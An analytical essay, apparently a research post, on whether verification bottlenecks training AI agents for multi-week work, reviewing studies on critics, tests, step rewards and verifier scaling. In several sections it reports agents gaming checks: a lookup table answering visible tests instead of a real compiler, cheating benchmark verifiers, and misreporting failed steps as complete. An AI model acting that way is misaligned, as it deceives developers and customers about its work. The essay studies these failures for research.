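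After Christiano left the discussion, another commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* raised what is probably the most serious objection to his position. Confirming a specific problem is easy, but people who rely on a program want to know that it has no serious problems. An AI system can keep reporting bugs for a programmer to fix, but when it stops, the programmer doesn't know whether the program has no more bugs or the system can't find them.

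The two claims have different logical forms. If F(x) means that the program misbehaves on input x, then

"There is a flaw" is ∃x F(x), or "for at least one x, F(x) holds"

"There is no flaw" is ∀x ¬F(x), or "for every x, F(x) does not hold"

A single input that opens a stranger's private photos proves the first claim, however long it took to find. The second claim covers every possible input, and a text box that accepts 100 characters has more possible inputs than anyone could test, so even a million successful tests would not prove it. Sometimes a short general proof exists, but theorists expect that for many problems in NP, "no" answers have no short proofs. For example, a completed grid proves that a large sudoku has a solution, but proving that it has none may take an enormous search.

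Suppose a critic model looks for flaws in an output, a person checks each flaw it reports, and the developer rejects the output only if the person confirms one. If the person never confirms a false report, sound work always passes, so the true acceptance rate a is 1. If the critic finds a flaw in a share d of flawed outputs, the false acceptance rate f is 1 − d. The strength of the training signal, a − f, is therefore d.

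A critic that finds flaws in 80% of flawed outputs would therefore give 80% of a perfect verifier's signal, which is plenty for training if its misses are random. It would be much less useful for deciding which outputs to accept. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, only about 36% of the outputs the critic passes would be sound. To raise that to 90%, the critic would have to find flaws in nearly 99% of flawed outputs.

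So Christiano's "meaningful probability" of catching bad work can be enough for training, as long as the agent doesn't learn which flaws the critic misses. If it does, that probability, d, falls during training. The developer may not notice, because the critic would also report fewer flaws if the work were improving.

Flaws in open-ended work can also be slow to confirm. If the critic reports that a cited paper doesn't support a claim, a person can open the paper and check, but someone may have to spend weeks repeating an experiment to confirm that it won't replicate. No single example can prove that a research question wasn't worth six weeks. Christiano drew most of his evidence from software, where, as he noted, an attacker can settle an argument about a vulnerability by breaking into the system.

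### Making work easier to check

People can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei gives the example of a competition mathematics problem, which becomes trivial to mark with an answer key. Good test cases do the same for programming exercises, because nobody has to read the code. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps only partly with checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", because a correct answer may not be on the list.

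In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim distinguishes two kinds of information that can help a checker. "Privileged" information, such as an answer key, is information the checker doesn't know how to produce from the problem and the proposed solution. "Auxiliary" information, such as tests a model writes for itself or a critique by another model, is information someone can produce from those two alone. Kim argues that without the key, a competition answer is almost as hard to check as to find, because the checker can't tell from a bare number how anyone arrived at it. Auxiliary information saves the checker effort but can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Multi-week open-ended work has no reference answer by definition, so developers have to grade it using auxiliary information or criteria that experts write for each project.

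Writing such criteria takes effort once and saves effort on every rollout. Suppose experts need 15 working days to write thorough tests for a six-week project, or one day to review a single output by hand. The two approaches take equal time at 15 rollouts, and beyond that the tests save time. For the thousand projects imagined earlier, with eight rollouts each, writing tests would take 15,000 days, nearly twice the 8,000 days of direct review. A second pass through the same projects would bring direct review to 16,000 days, while the tests would already be written. A developer who trains on each project many times could therefore justify preparation that wouldn't be worthwhile for a customer who buys one project. But every extra pass also gives the agent more chances to find what the tests leave out.

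Code can pass real tests and still not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests score the results. Four active maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one, and said whether they would accept them. METR estimates that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency among reviewers. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

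Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so later agents may write more acceptable patches. The gap between what the tests measure and what maintainers want would still matter for training, because an agent rewarded only for passing the tests has no incentive to close it.

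The maintainers were not perfectly reliable either. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. They lacked some of the automated tools they would normally use. Many of the disagreements concerned finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Still, the human-written solutions in the sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average. If experts disagree this often about such small changes, Wei's first condition will be hard to meet for a six-week project.

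Formal proof offers a much stronger guarantee than tests because it can establish that a claim holds for all possible inputs. A program such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof, so a reader has to trust only the checker and the statement of the theorem. Outside mathematics, the hard part is writing the statement to be proved. Formally describing everything a customer wants from an app may take as much work as writing the app, and the customer may not know all of it at the start. Proving that the software meets an incomplete description doesn't show that it meets the missing requirements.

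A developer can also require agents to deliver work in a form that is easy to audit. Many websites let visitors use a small set of formatting commands but not raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because harmful HTML is hard to recognise. A developer could likewise require a research agent to supply, with every result, a script that recalculates it from the raw data. This turns Christiano's advice to send back unclear work into a standing rule. A reviewer could then catch invented calculations by running the script, though not invented data. The rule would also reject some good work, such as an argument about which of two theories explains more, because no script could reproduce it.

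In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) expects this kind of preparation to spread to ordinary writing. He predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing which properties several language models have verified, such as factual accuracy, logical consistency, novelty and readability. He advises people to ask a model for both an answer and a way to verify it. His examples include a tax return checked against each tax rule and a legal memo with each citation checked.

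Those two examples suit the method well because the rules and citations form a finite list and each has a fairly clear answer. Novelty is much harder to check, since confirming that an idea is new means comparing it with everything anyone has written. Several ticks in a row are also weaker evidence than they look if the models tend to miss the same errors. Cunningham lists the quality of an academic paper among the things that are hard to verify. He expects verification to get easier as models improve, so for research his prediction depends on better verifiers as well as better-prepared documents.

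### Poor attempts and hard checks

A task may also look impossible to check because nobody has yet produced an attempt worth checking. In 2026 a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on debate as a safety method. Each model had three attempts. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit a handwritten image shows. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which picks the winner after seeing only six.

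The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met. That number had been rising since GPT-3.5, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when attempts were marked only as right or wrong, because almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed and most from GPT-5 onwards succeeded. The researcher concluded that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for training with verifiable rewards, when the real obstacle was that the attempts were too poor for any verifier to tell apart.

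The mechanism is plausible because the agent learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all score zero, whereas partial credit would show which failures came closer to success. A developer who trained an agent on such a task before the agent was capable of it could easily blame the verifier for the lack of progress.

However, the researcher had a published paper to grade against, so the 14 requirements describe a known method, much like an answer key. Someone grading a new research project has no finished version to base such a list on, and other experts might want different items on it. The experiment also covered only one task, and the newer models may have learned about the 2018 paper in training.

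Some details suggest that checking gets harder as attempts improve. GPT-3's code was so muddled that anyone could reject it at a glance. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote versions that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two opponents cooperate. A reviewer has to understand the game to notice that. Better attempts give a verifier more differences to detect, but it also has to check them more carefully, at least until the agent makes very few mistakes.

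### What review costs in practice

People who say that checking is easier than doing usually have a human worker in mind. Suppose an engineer takes ten hours to write a change to a program and a colleague takes one hour to review it, adding 10% to the time. If an agent writes the same change in 20 minutes, the review takes three times as long as the writing, even though the review is no harder.

Something similar has happened on a large scale at one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code, and active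 developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. People did not keep up by reviewing faster:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
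| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number approved without comment roughly doubled. After adjustment for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. He et al. warn that the company may have applied its AI label to particular kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI authorship caused the delay.

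People who think checking is easy can point out that code quality did not obviously fall. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or perhaps the automated reviewers did it well enough. But these measures cover short periods and don't capture many defects, incidents and maintenance costs. He et al. take them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out a gradual one. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new code repositories, so other firms may see different results.

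Whether or not quality suffered, the company gave most of the checking to AI judges when it didn't have enough people to do it. A developer training agents would be tempted to do the same, with the added danger that the judges' mistakes would affect what the agents learn. Researchers have only begun to measure how accurate automated code reviewers are.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), one analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but about 9% more human comments.

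A simple model by Cunningham suggests why review might become harder even if the work gets no worse. Suppose a reader cares about a document's quality, q, but at first sees only

s = q + p

where p is polish, such as clean prose and correct formatting. As long as careful people produce both quality and polish, s is a good guide to q, and a reviewer can skim. Once a language model supplies polish to everyone, s reveals much less about q. The reviewer then has to examine the substance or rely on the author's reputation, and one rollout among thousands from the same agent has no reputation of its own.

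For long tasks, the most useful figure would be the ratio of review time to production time, measured on tasks of increasing length. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch from scratch, but its post reports neither time. In the AgentHorizon benchmark of computer work, the human review passes took roughly 15 times as long as the recordings they checked, which is indirect but rather discouraging evidence. Those passes had to produce labels reliable enough for a benchmark, so everyday grading could be much quicker. But a developer who wants similarly reliable rewards can't assume that checking will take less time than doing the work.

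## Can long work be checked in pieces?

If judging six weeks of work as a whole is impractical, a developer may be able to train an agent on small parts of long work, each with its own quick check. People who make this argument suggest three ways to do it. The developer could train only on short tasks and rely on the skills carrying over to long ones. She could reward each step of a long task as the agent takes it. Or she could leave much of the checking to the agent, which would write its own tests and keep working until they pass.

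### Training on short tasks

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn long reasoning from short problems alone. They joined grade-school mathematics problems into chains, in which the answer to one problem becomes a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, which comes to $10. A girl then wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and after savings and gifts she is $5 short. The 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that a man writes to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. The reward depends only on whether this final answer is correct, so longer chains need no extra grading.

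The researchers trained a small Qwen model on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five. For comparison, they used the same amount of computing to train on single problems only and, separately, on chains of five only.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of five | Trained on growing chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
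| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 20.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 9.8% |

Practice on single problems did almost nothing for the chains, which counts against the hope that a model good at every short task will also be good at long ones. If mistakes were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve 82.8% × 82.8% = 68.5% of pairs, but this one solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues therefore write the chance that the work is still correct after problem j as

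s_j = p × σ_j × s_{j−1}

where p is accuracy on a single problem and σ_j is the reliability of skills that matter only in a chain, such as keeping track of earlier results. Their figures imply that σ₂ rose from 0.51 to 0.79 over the whole training, while p rose only from 0.83 to 0.86.

Starting with short chains helps by reducing the number of groups in which every rollout fails. The untrained model solved 3.6% of five-problem chains. If all chains were equally hard, about 75% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no success. After training on chains of up to four problems, the model solved 9.2% of five-problem chains, which would reduce the share of these useless groups to 46%.

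Some of the gains carried over to tests without explicit chains. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single problems. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on logic puzzles but fell from 3.7% to 2.6% on geometry.

Motwani and colleagues call the chained problems "relatively artificial". The prompt lists the pieces in order, whereas much of a real six-week project consists of working out what the pieces are. Each piece also has one right answer, and a mistake in any of them tends to change the final number, so checking that number effectively checks everything. By contrast, an analyst who defines a customer group badly in week one can still deliver a market study that reads well in week six. The experiment shows carry-over from short checkable work to longer checkable work, but the reply also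 depends on carry-over to work that nobody can check easily.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, came closer to real projects by training an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers, which can take it more than 12 hours per paper. They stopped each attempt at a time limit, had a judge model score the code written so far, and lengthened the limit with each stage of training. The agent's score on PaperBench, a benchmark of such reproductions, rose from 38.6% to 62.6%. But 17.3 of those 24 points came from imitating recorded attempts by a stronger model, and only 6.7 from reinforcement learning. The judge also used scoring criteria that another agent had written from the published paper and its official code, neither of which exists for a project that nobody has done before.

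### Rewarding each step

Rewards for individual steps would show an agent which parts of a long attempt helped, provided that something can tell good steps from bad ones. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, used programs that can already solve the task. They trained a small Qwen model on sudoku, Minesweeper and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. At each position, their method works as follows:

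1. The model proposes four moves.
2. A solver works out which moves are best from that position.
3. A best move earns +1, any other legal move earns 0, and an illegal or unreadable move earns −1.
4. The update compares each reward with the average of the four and makes the better moves more likely.
5. The game continues with one of the highest-scoring moves, so the model gets more practice in promising positions.

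In Sokoban, the solver searches for the shortest solution. If a position is 12 moves from completion, every move that leads to a position 11 moves away earns +1. In Minesweeper, the solver counts the layouts that fit the visible numbers, without looking at the hidden mines. When no square is certain, it prefers the one least likely to hold a mine. A sensible guess therefore earns the full reward even if it hits a mine, whereas a reward for winning would penalize the guess for bad luck.

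The model solved no sudokus before training and 80.6% after it, compared with 29.0% when the reward came only at the end. It won 32.6% of Minesweeper games, compared with 4.2% with only a final reward, and 28.4% of Sokoban games, compared with 12.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the methods used different amounts of computing and each figure comes from a single trained model, but the sudoku gap is very large.

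The method relies on the solver to judge each step correctly, so it only works for tasks that a program can already solve. Nobody has a solver that can identify, in week two of a research project, which experiment lies on the shortest path to a useful result. Several next steps may also be good for different reasons, and a solver that rewards only one path would give some of them no reward. In a test of general tool use, Yuan and colleagues replaced the solver with an expert language model and still got better results than with a final reward. But the expert model's judgment of a step is only an opinion, and the agent may learn to exploit its mistakes.

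Past attempts at the same task can also help score unfinished ones. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a strong model compares earlier coding attempts that passed the tests with ones that failed, then writes criteria that separate them, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing. A judge model uses these criteria to score new attempts before they finish. The judge's ranking of two attempts matched the final test results only about 60–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, an agent trained this way solved 51.6% of test problems, slightly more than the 49.7% solved by one trained on complete attempts with real tests, and its training used about half as many tokens. This fits the earlier finding that a noisy reward can work if its errors are mostly random. However, the criteria came from finished attempts with trustworthy test results,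 which multi-week open-ended work doesn't have.

Rewards for parts of a task can also encourage an agent to collect partial credit without finishing the task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided 46 command-line tasks into subtasks and scored each run by a weighted average. Out of 782 runs by 17 models, 50 scored at least 0.95 and 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95. A pass mark of 0.95 would treat those 90 near misses like the 241 runs that achieved almost nothing, so partial credit gives an agent much more to learn from in training. But if a task has ten equally weighted parts and the last is to make the other nine work together, an agent can earn 0.9 without ever managing the last part.

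### Letting the agent write its own checks

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt makes a strong case for agents that check their own work on software engineering (SWE) tasks. The agent writes a set of tests, runs them, fixes what fails and repeats. Poor decisions usually do limited damage because a later test reveals them.

Greenblatt estimated that by 1 March, public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He thought this was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, although he had expected only four times. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and 20 times that is 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks. He thought the horizon at 90% success was much shorter.

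Greenblatt tried the method on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One project came close to or beat a large closed-source program in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low in both projects. Greenblatt also had to remind the agents to keep going and to clean up their code. These are one researcher's impressions, and he did not say what the projects were, so other people can't check the estimate.

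To explain why agents do so well on such work, he sorts tasks into three levels:

1. Software tasks that the agent can check easily and cheaply as it works.
2. Tasks that developers can readily check for training or evaluation, but that the agent can't easily check itself.
3. Tasks that are harder for anyone to check.

Greenblatt thinks the gap between levels 1 and 2 is much larger than the gap between levels 2 and 3. If he is right, the usual bottleneck argument may misidentify the main difficulty. Developers lose their source of reward between levels 2 and 3, so a shortage of training verifiers should cause the larger drop there. A larger drop between levels 1 and 2 suggests that agents depend more on feedback while they work. But nobody has measured the levels carefully, and training on checkable tasks may carry over to level 3.

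Greenblatt himself doubts some of that carry-over. He finds that agents have poor judgment, by which he means making reasonable choices in cases that aren't straightforward. He also finds that their judgment improves much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. He tentatively suggests that judgment comes mostly from a model's initial training on text or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't yet transfer well between fields. On small research projects, he could often compensate by making the agent work more thoroughly, though this led to a lot of low-value work. On an AI research task that needed good ideas, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress.

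In the discussion of the post, a commenter argued that these tasks are long in total but easy to divide. The commenter proposed measuring a task by how many hours each person would need if unlimited people worked on it in turn. When the task is to copy an existing program with ready-made tests, a newcomer can pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, fix the failure and leave. By this measure, the tasks may be only a few days or a week long. The commenter also expected such a team to make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover and to write code that is hard to maintain, much as the agents did.

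Greenblatt replied that a length of a few days was reasonably likely on that measure. He added that agents able to work this way could still speed up AI research a lot, because many of them can work at once and they take in written notes quickly. But the exchange makes his projects weaker evidence about other work. If the agents succeeded largely because the work divided neatly, they may do much worse on a project whose parts depend heavily on each other.

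Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas would reach years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this forecast by November. A fair test would need projects that take people years and a way to tell whether the agents had finished them.

### What fifty approved pieces can hide

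Suppose a six-week project has 50 pieces, and each has a 2% chance of containing an error that its check misses. An agent that gets one piece in ten wrong, with a check that catches 80% of its errors, would have about that rate. If the errors are independent, the chance that the finished project contains at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. To reduce it to 10%, the rate for each piece would have to fall to about 0.2%.

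A 2% error rate would hardly affect training on the separate pieces if the errors were random, but it matters a great deal to a customer who needs the whole project to work, or to a developer who treats 50 approvals as proof that it does.

Later work can expose an early error if that work depends on the faulty piece and fails visibly. Suppose piece 3 of a program saves dates in the wrong format and piece 20 sorts records by date. If the records come out in the wrong order, the agent has a reason to look for the cause. But it might instead add a conversion to piece 20 and write a test that treats the converted dates as correct. This hides the error, which becomes harder to fix as more pieces rely on the conversion. An error can also stay hidden because nothing uses the faulty piece, as with a backup that nobody tries to restore.

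Other faults don't belong to any single piece. A market study may define "active customer" differently in chapters two and five, though each chapter is sound by itself. A reviewer who checks 50 pieces one at a time compares none of the 1,225 pairs they form. A program's architecture may work today but make every future change slow. The program may also meet all 50 written requirements and still be the wrong one, because the customer needed something nobody wrote down.

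Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that this is true of projects in general, because people use some high-level skills throughout the working day rather than as separate tasks. Early evidence is consistent with this. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects couldn't easily use as it was, for reasons including poor test coverage, formatting and general code quality. The models were from early 2025, and the tasks were much shorter than the projects discussed here.

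### When agents build on their own code

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 software projects, each with 5 to 15 dependent steps. In one project, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then updates it, one version at a time, to 5.5. Each step has a time limit of two to four hours and builds on the code the agent wrote in the previous step. Automated tests, most of them hidden, grade the new work, and most of the graders also retest earlier work.

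Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed the whole project in only 18.5% of its attempts. On 38 of the 69 projects, no model succeeded in any of four attempts.

Even 18.5% is higher than it would be if steps were independent. With a 56.8% chance of passing each step, an agent would then complete an eight-step project only about 1% of the time. Successes and failures cluster. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps after a passed step but only 14.1% after a failed one. Inherited errors probably explain part of this gap, but weak models and hard projects would also produce runs of failures. Zeng and colleagues suggest starting each step from a correct solution to separate the effect of inherited errors from these other causes.

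If errors in the 50-piece example tend to occur together, fewer than 64% of projects will contain one, but the affected projects will contain more of them.

The agents were poor judges of whether they had finished. In 52% of failed steps, they reported the work as complete without mentioning any failed check or missing requirement. Steps reported this way failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps. Steps seldom failed for lack of time, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit.

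The agents' own tests often confirmed their misunderstandings. In a web page layout project, Claude Fable 5.1 passed all the public tests but got the size of some elements wrong. The public tests included 2 cases of the relevant kind, while the hidden tests included 22. In a mail program, Qwen 3.8 Max swapped two parts of a command to match a test it had written itself, which contradicted the official standard in its workspace. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that a program returned an invalid number where the documentation specified zero, but kept the behaviour because it matched the code from the previous step.

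Agents compared their work with something independent more often in successful attempts than in unsuccessful ones. In one attempt at a project, GPT-6 Astra updated a software library without being asked, which changed how the program handled two web requests. In another attempt, an agent made the same update, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the change. The checks that agents wrote themselves worked much better when they had a reliable outside reference, which a new research project may not have.

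Multi-step SWE falls mostly at Greenblatt's second level, because the graders could check the work more reliably than the agents could. The low completion rates fit his view that agents struggle at that level. They don't refute his forecast, because a project counted as complete only if every step passed, and the benchmark doesn't include an estimate of how long people would need.

The benchmark also shows that checking work in pieces can take a lot of preparation. Each of its 574 steps needed a verifier, and experienced engineers reviewed every project twice. The researchers then attacked their own verifiers and found many ways to cheat. For example, a program that stored its earlier outputs appeared to make an encryption function 194 times faster, while the reference solution made it 38 times faster. The researchers blocked the tricks they found, but dividing a project into more pieces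 gives an agent more verifiers to exploit.

### Features that work alone but not together

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how much checking pieces separately can miss. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests for individual features and run them as often as they liked, but hidden tests combined those features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables and whether it can group the results, while a hidden test requires both in one query. The written specification already required such combinations.

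Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how it searched for solutions. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks had large gaps and some big ones did not. One agent was supposed to write a compiler but produced a 2,900-line program that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

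Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. The agent that wrote the lookup table plainly cheated, but an agent that tries and fails to make two features work together may simply lack the skill. The difference matters less for training, because a developer who rewards only the visible tests gives both agents the same score as an agent whose program works.

The gap persisted as agents kept revising their programs, and in several set-ups the worst cases got worse. This is a warning about Greenblatt's procedure, because an agent can keep improving its results on a set of tests without improving the program as a whole. These agents worked towards a fixed set of tests, and agents that add new tests as they go may do better. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none closed them completely.

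Hidden tests seem to matter less for short programs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) looked for cheating on small programming problems and found that extra hidden tests added very little, while a judge model was highly effective in clear cases. A short program has few features to combine, so checking its parts comes much closer to checking the whole.

A developer could respond to SpecBench by adding tests of the whole program to the reward. This works well for software with a complete specification because the tests can run automatically, although the developer would need to keep some of them hidden. For a market study or a new research project, someone still has to judge whether the parts agree and whether the result answers the right question. Approving the pieces first could make that final judgment quicker. But if it cut expert review from a day to half a day per rollout,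 the 8,000 rollouts imagined earlier would still need 4,000 days of review.

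## Do verifiers improve as fast as the agents they check?

Even when a project is checked in pieces, someone still has to judge the whole, and developers would like a model to do it. People who expect checking to stop limiting training often add that models will get better at this without special effort. A judge model is a language model like the agent it grades, so the training that makes the next agent better at research should also make the next judge better at assessing research. Developers could then rely on an imperfect verifier, as long as it improved as fast as the agent.

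Verifiers tend to improve when developers build them on better models. But better agents make subtler mistakes, and developers give them harder tasks. So a verifier can become more capable and still catch a smaller share of errors.

### What falling behind does to rewards

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output, so a = 1. By the acceptance formula given earlier, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

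(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

At first, the agent succeeds 50% of the time, and the verifier accepts 10% of its wrong outputs. After training, the agent succeeds 90% of the time on the same tasks, but its remaining mistakes are subtler and the verifier accepts 40% of them. The developer then moves the agent to harder tasks, where it succeeds only 10% of the time.

| Per 100 outputs | p | f | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Wrong among accepted |
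|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, before training | 50% | 10% | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| Original tasks, after training | 90% | 40% | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| New, harder tasks | 10% | 40% | 10 | 36 | 78% |

On the original tasks, the verifier became four times as likely to accept a wrong output, but a larger share of the outputs it accepted were correct because the agent made so few mistakes. On the new tasks, most of the outputs the same verifier rewards are wrong.

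In these examples there are f(1 − p)/p wrong acceptances for every correct one. That ratio stays constant only if f is proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds that an output is correct. On the original tasks the odds rose from 1:1 to 9:1, so f could have risen to 90% without making acceptances less reliable than at the start. On the new tasks the odds are 1:9, so f would have to fall to about 1.1% to keep the same reliability.

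A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of tasks is weak evidence of whether it is keeping up with the agent, because training is most useful on tasks the agent still often fails, and those are the hardest for the verifier to check. Mistakenly accepting failed work would do the most harm if the agent could learn to trigger these mistakes, since random ones mainly slow learning.

### Measuring the generation-verification gap

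The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at recognising good outputs than at producing them. Researchers calculate it in several ways. A hypothetical model might answer 40% of questions correctly, and accept 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones.

- Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, use the "verification gain", which is accuracy among accepted answers minus accuracy among all answers. Here it is 64% − 40% = 24 points.
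- Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compare a model's accuracy at judging its own answers with its accuracy at producing them. Here the difference is 74% − 40% = 34 points.
- Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, take the share of questions on which at least one of several attempts is right, and subtract the share on which the verifier selects a right one. If those shares are 90% and 64%, the gap is 26 points.

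A large gap is good by the measures of Zhou and Davidson, because it means the verifier has information that the answers alone don't show. It is bad by Saad-Falcon's measure, because it means the verifier is failing to find correct answers that exist. A useless verifier can also appear to have a gap on the first kind of measure. If the invented model rejected all its answers, it would be right about the 60% that are wrong and appear to have a gap of 20 points. For most of their results, Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score a verifier would get by always giving the more likely verdict.

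The best evidence for the co-improvement argument comes from *Mind the Gap* (2024), which measured the gap across models of different sizes. With almost every method, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers, even though they could answer some of the questions. With certain methods, such as having the model reason before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing used in the model's initial training. Larger models were therefore better at answering and also had more to gain from checking when these methods were used.

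That advantage may not extend to harder problems. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained with its own feedback on logic puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. It improved on puzzles with two or three characters, but without access to the correct answers, it could not produce useful feedback for puzzles with six to eight.

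All these measurements require known answers. Nobody can calculate the gap this way for a six-week project with many acceptable results, so anyone who applies the findings to such projects is extrapolating.

### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. A market study could involve all three: facts about competitors, the arithmetic in a forecast, and a sense of whether the report is good. They studied factual gaps because a researcher can control exactly which facts a model has seen.

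The researchers invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. They then tested whether each model could name the cure, confirm it when asked and reject a false one. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, though the gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly.

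Commercial models showed a similar pattern on real data. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score only 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. It could neither give nor check answers well for thinly documented facts, such as old lottery numbers, but it could do both well for heavily documented ones, such as recent share-index prices. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between the two abilities.

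For facts, the verifier's advantage is largest when the model has seen some data but not enough. A model has seen no such data about a new research finding, so it can't recognise the result as true the way it can recognise a correct basketball score. It can still check the finding's logic or rerun its code.

Training on new knowledge doesn't reliably remove the old, either. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with an updated version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. They found traces of it in commercial models, which were less likely to reject an incorrect chart position for a song if the song had held it a week earlier or later. A judge with this weakness might approve a project that relies on a superseded result, even if the same model would state the current result when asked.

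### Better agents make less visible mistakes

Zhou and colleagues tested more directly whether verifiers improve as fast as the models they check. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge all 15 models' solutions, including its own, without seeing the correct answers. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could calculate how often the verifier accepted correct and incorrect solutions in each of the 225 pairings.

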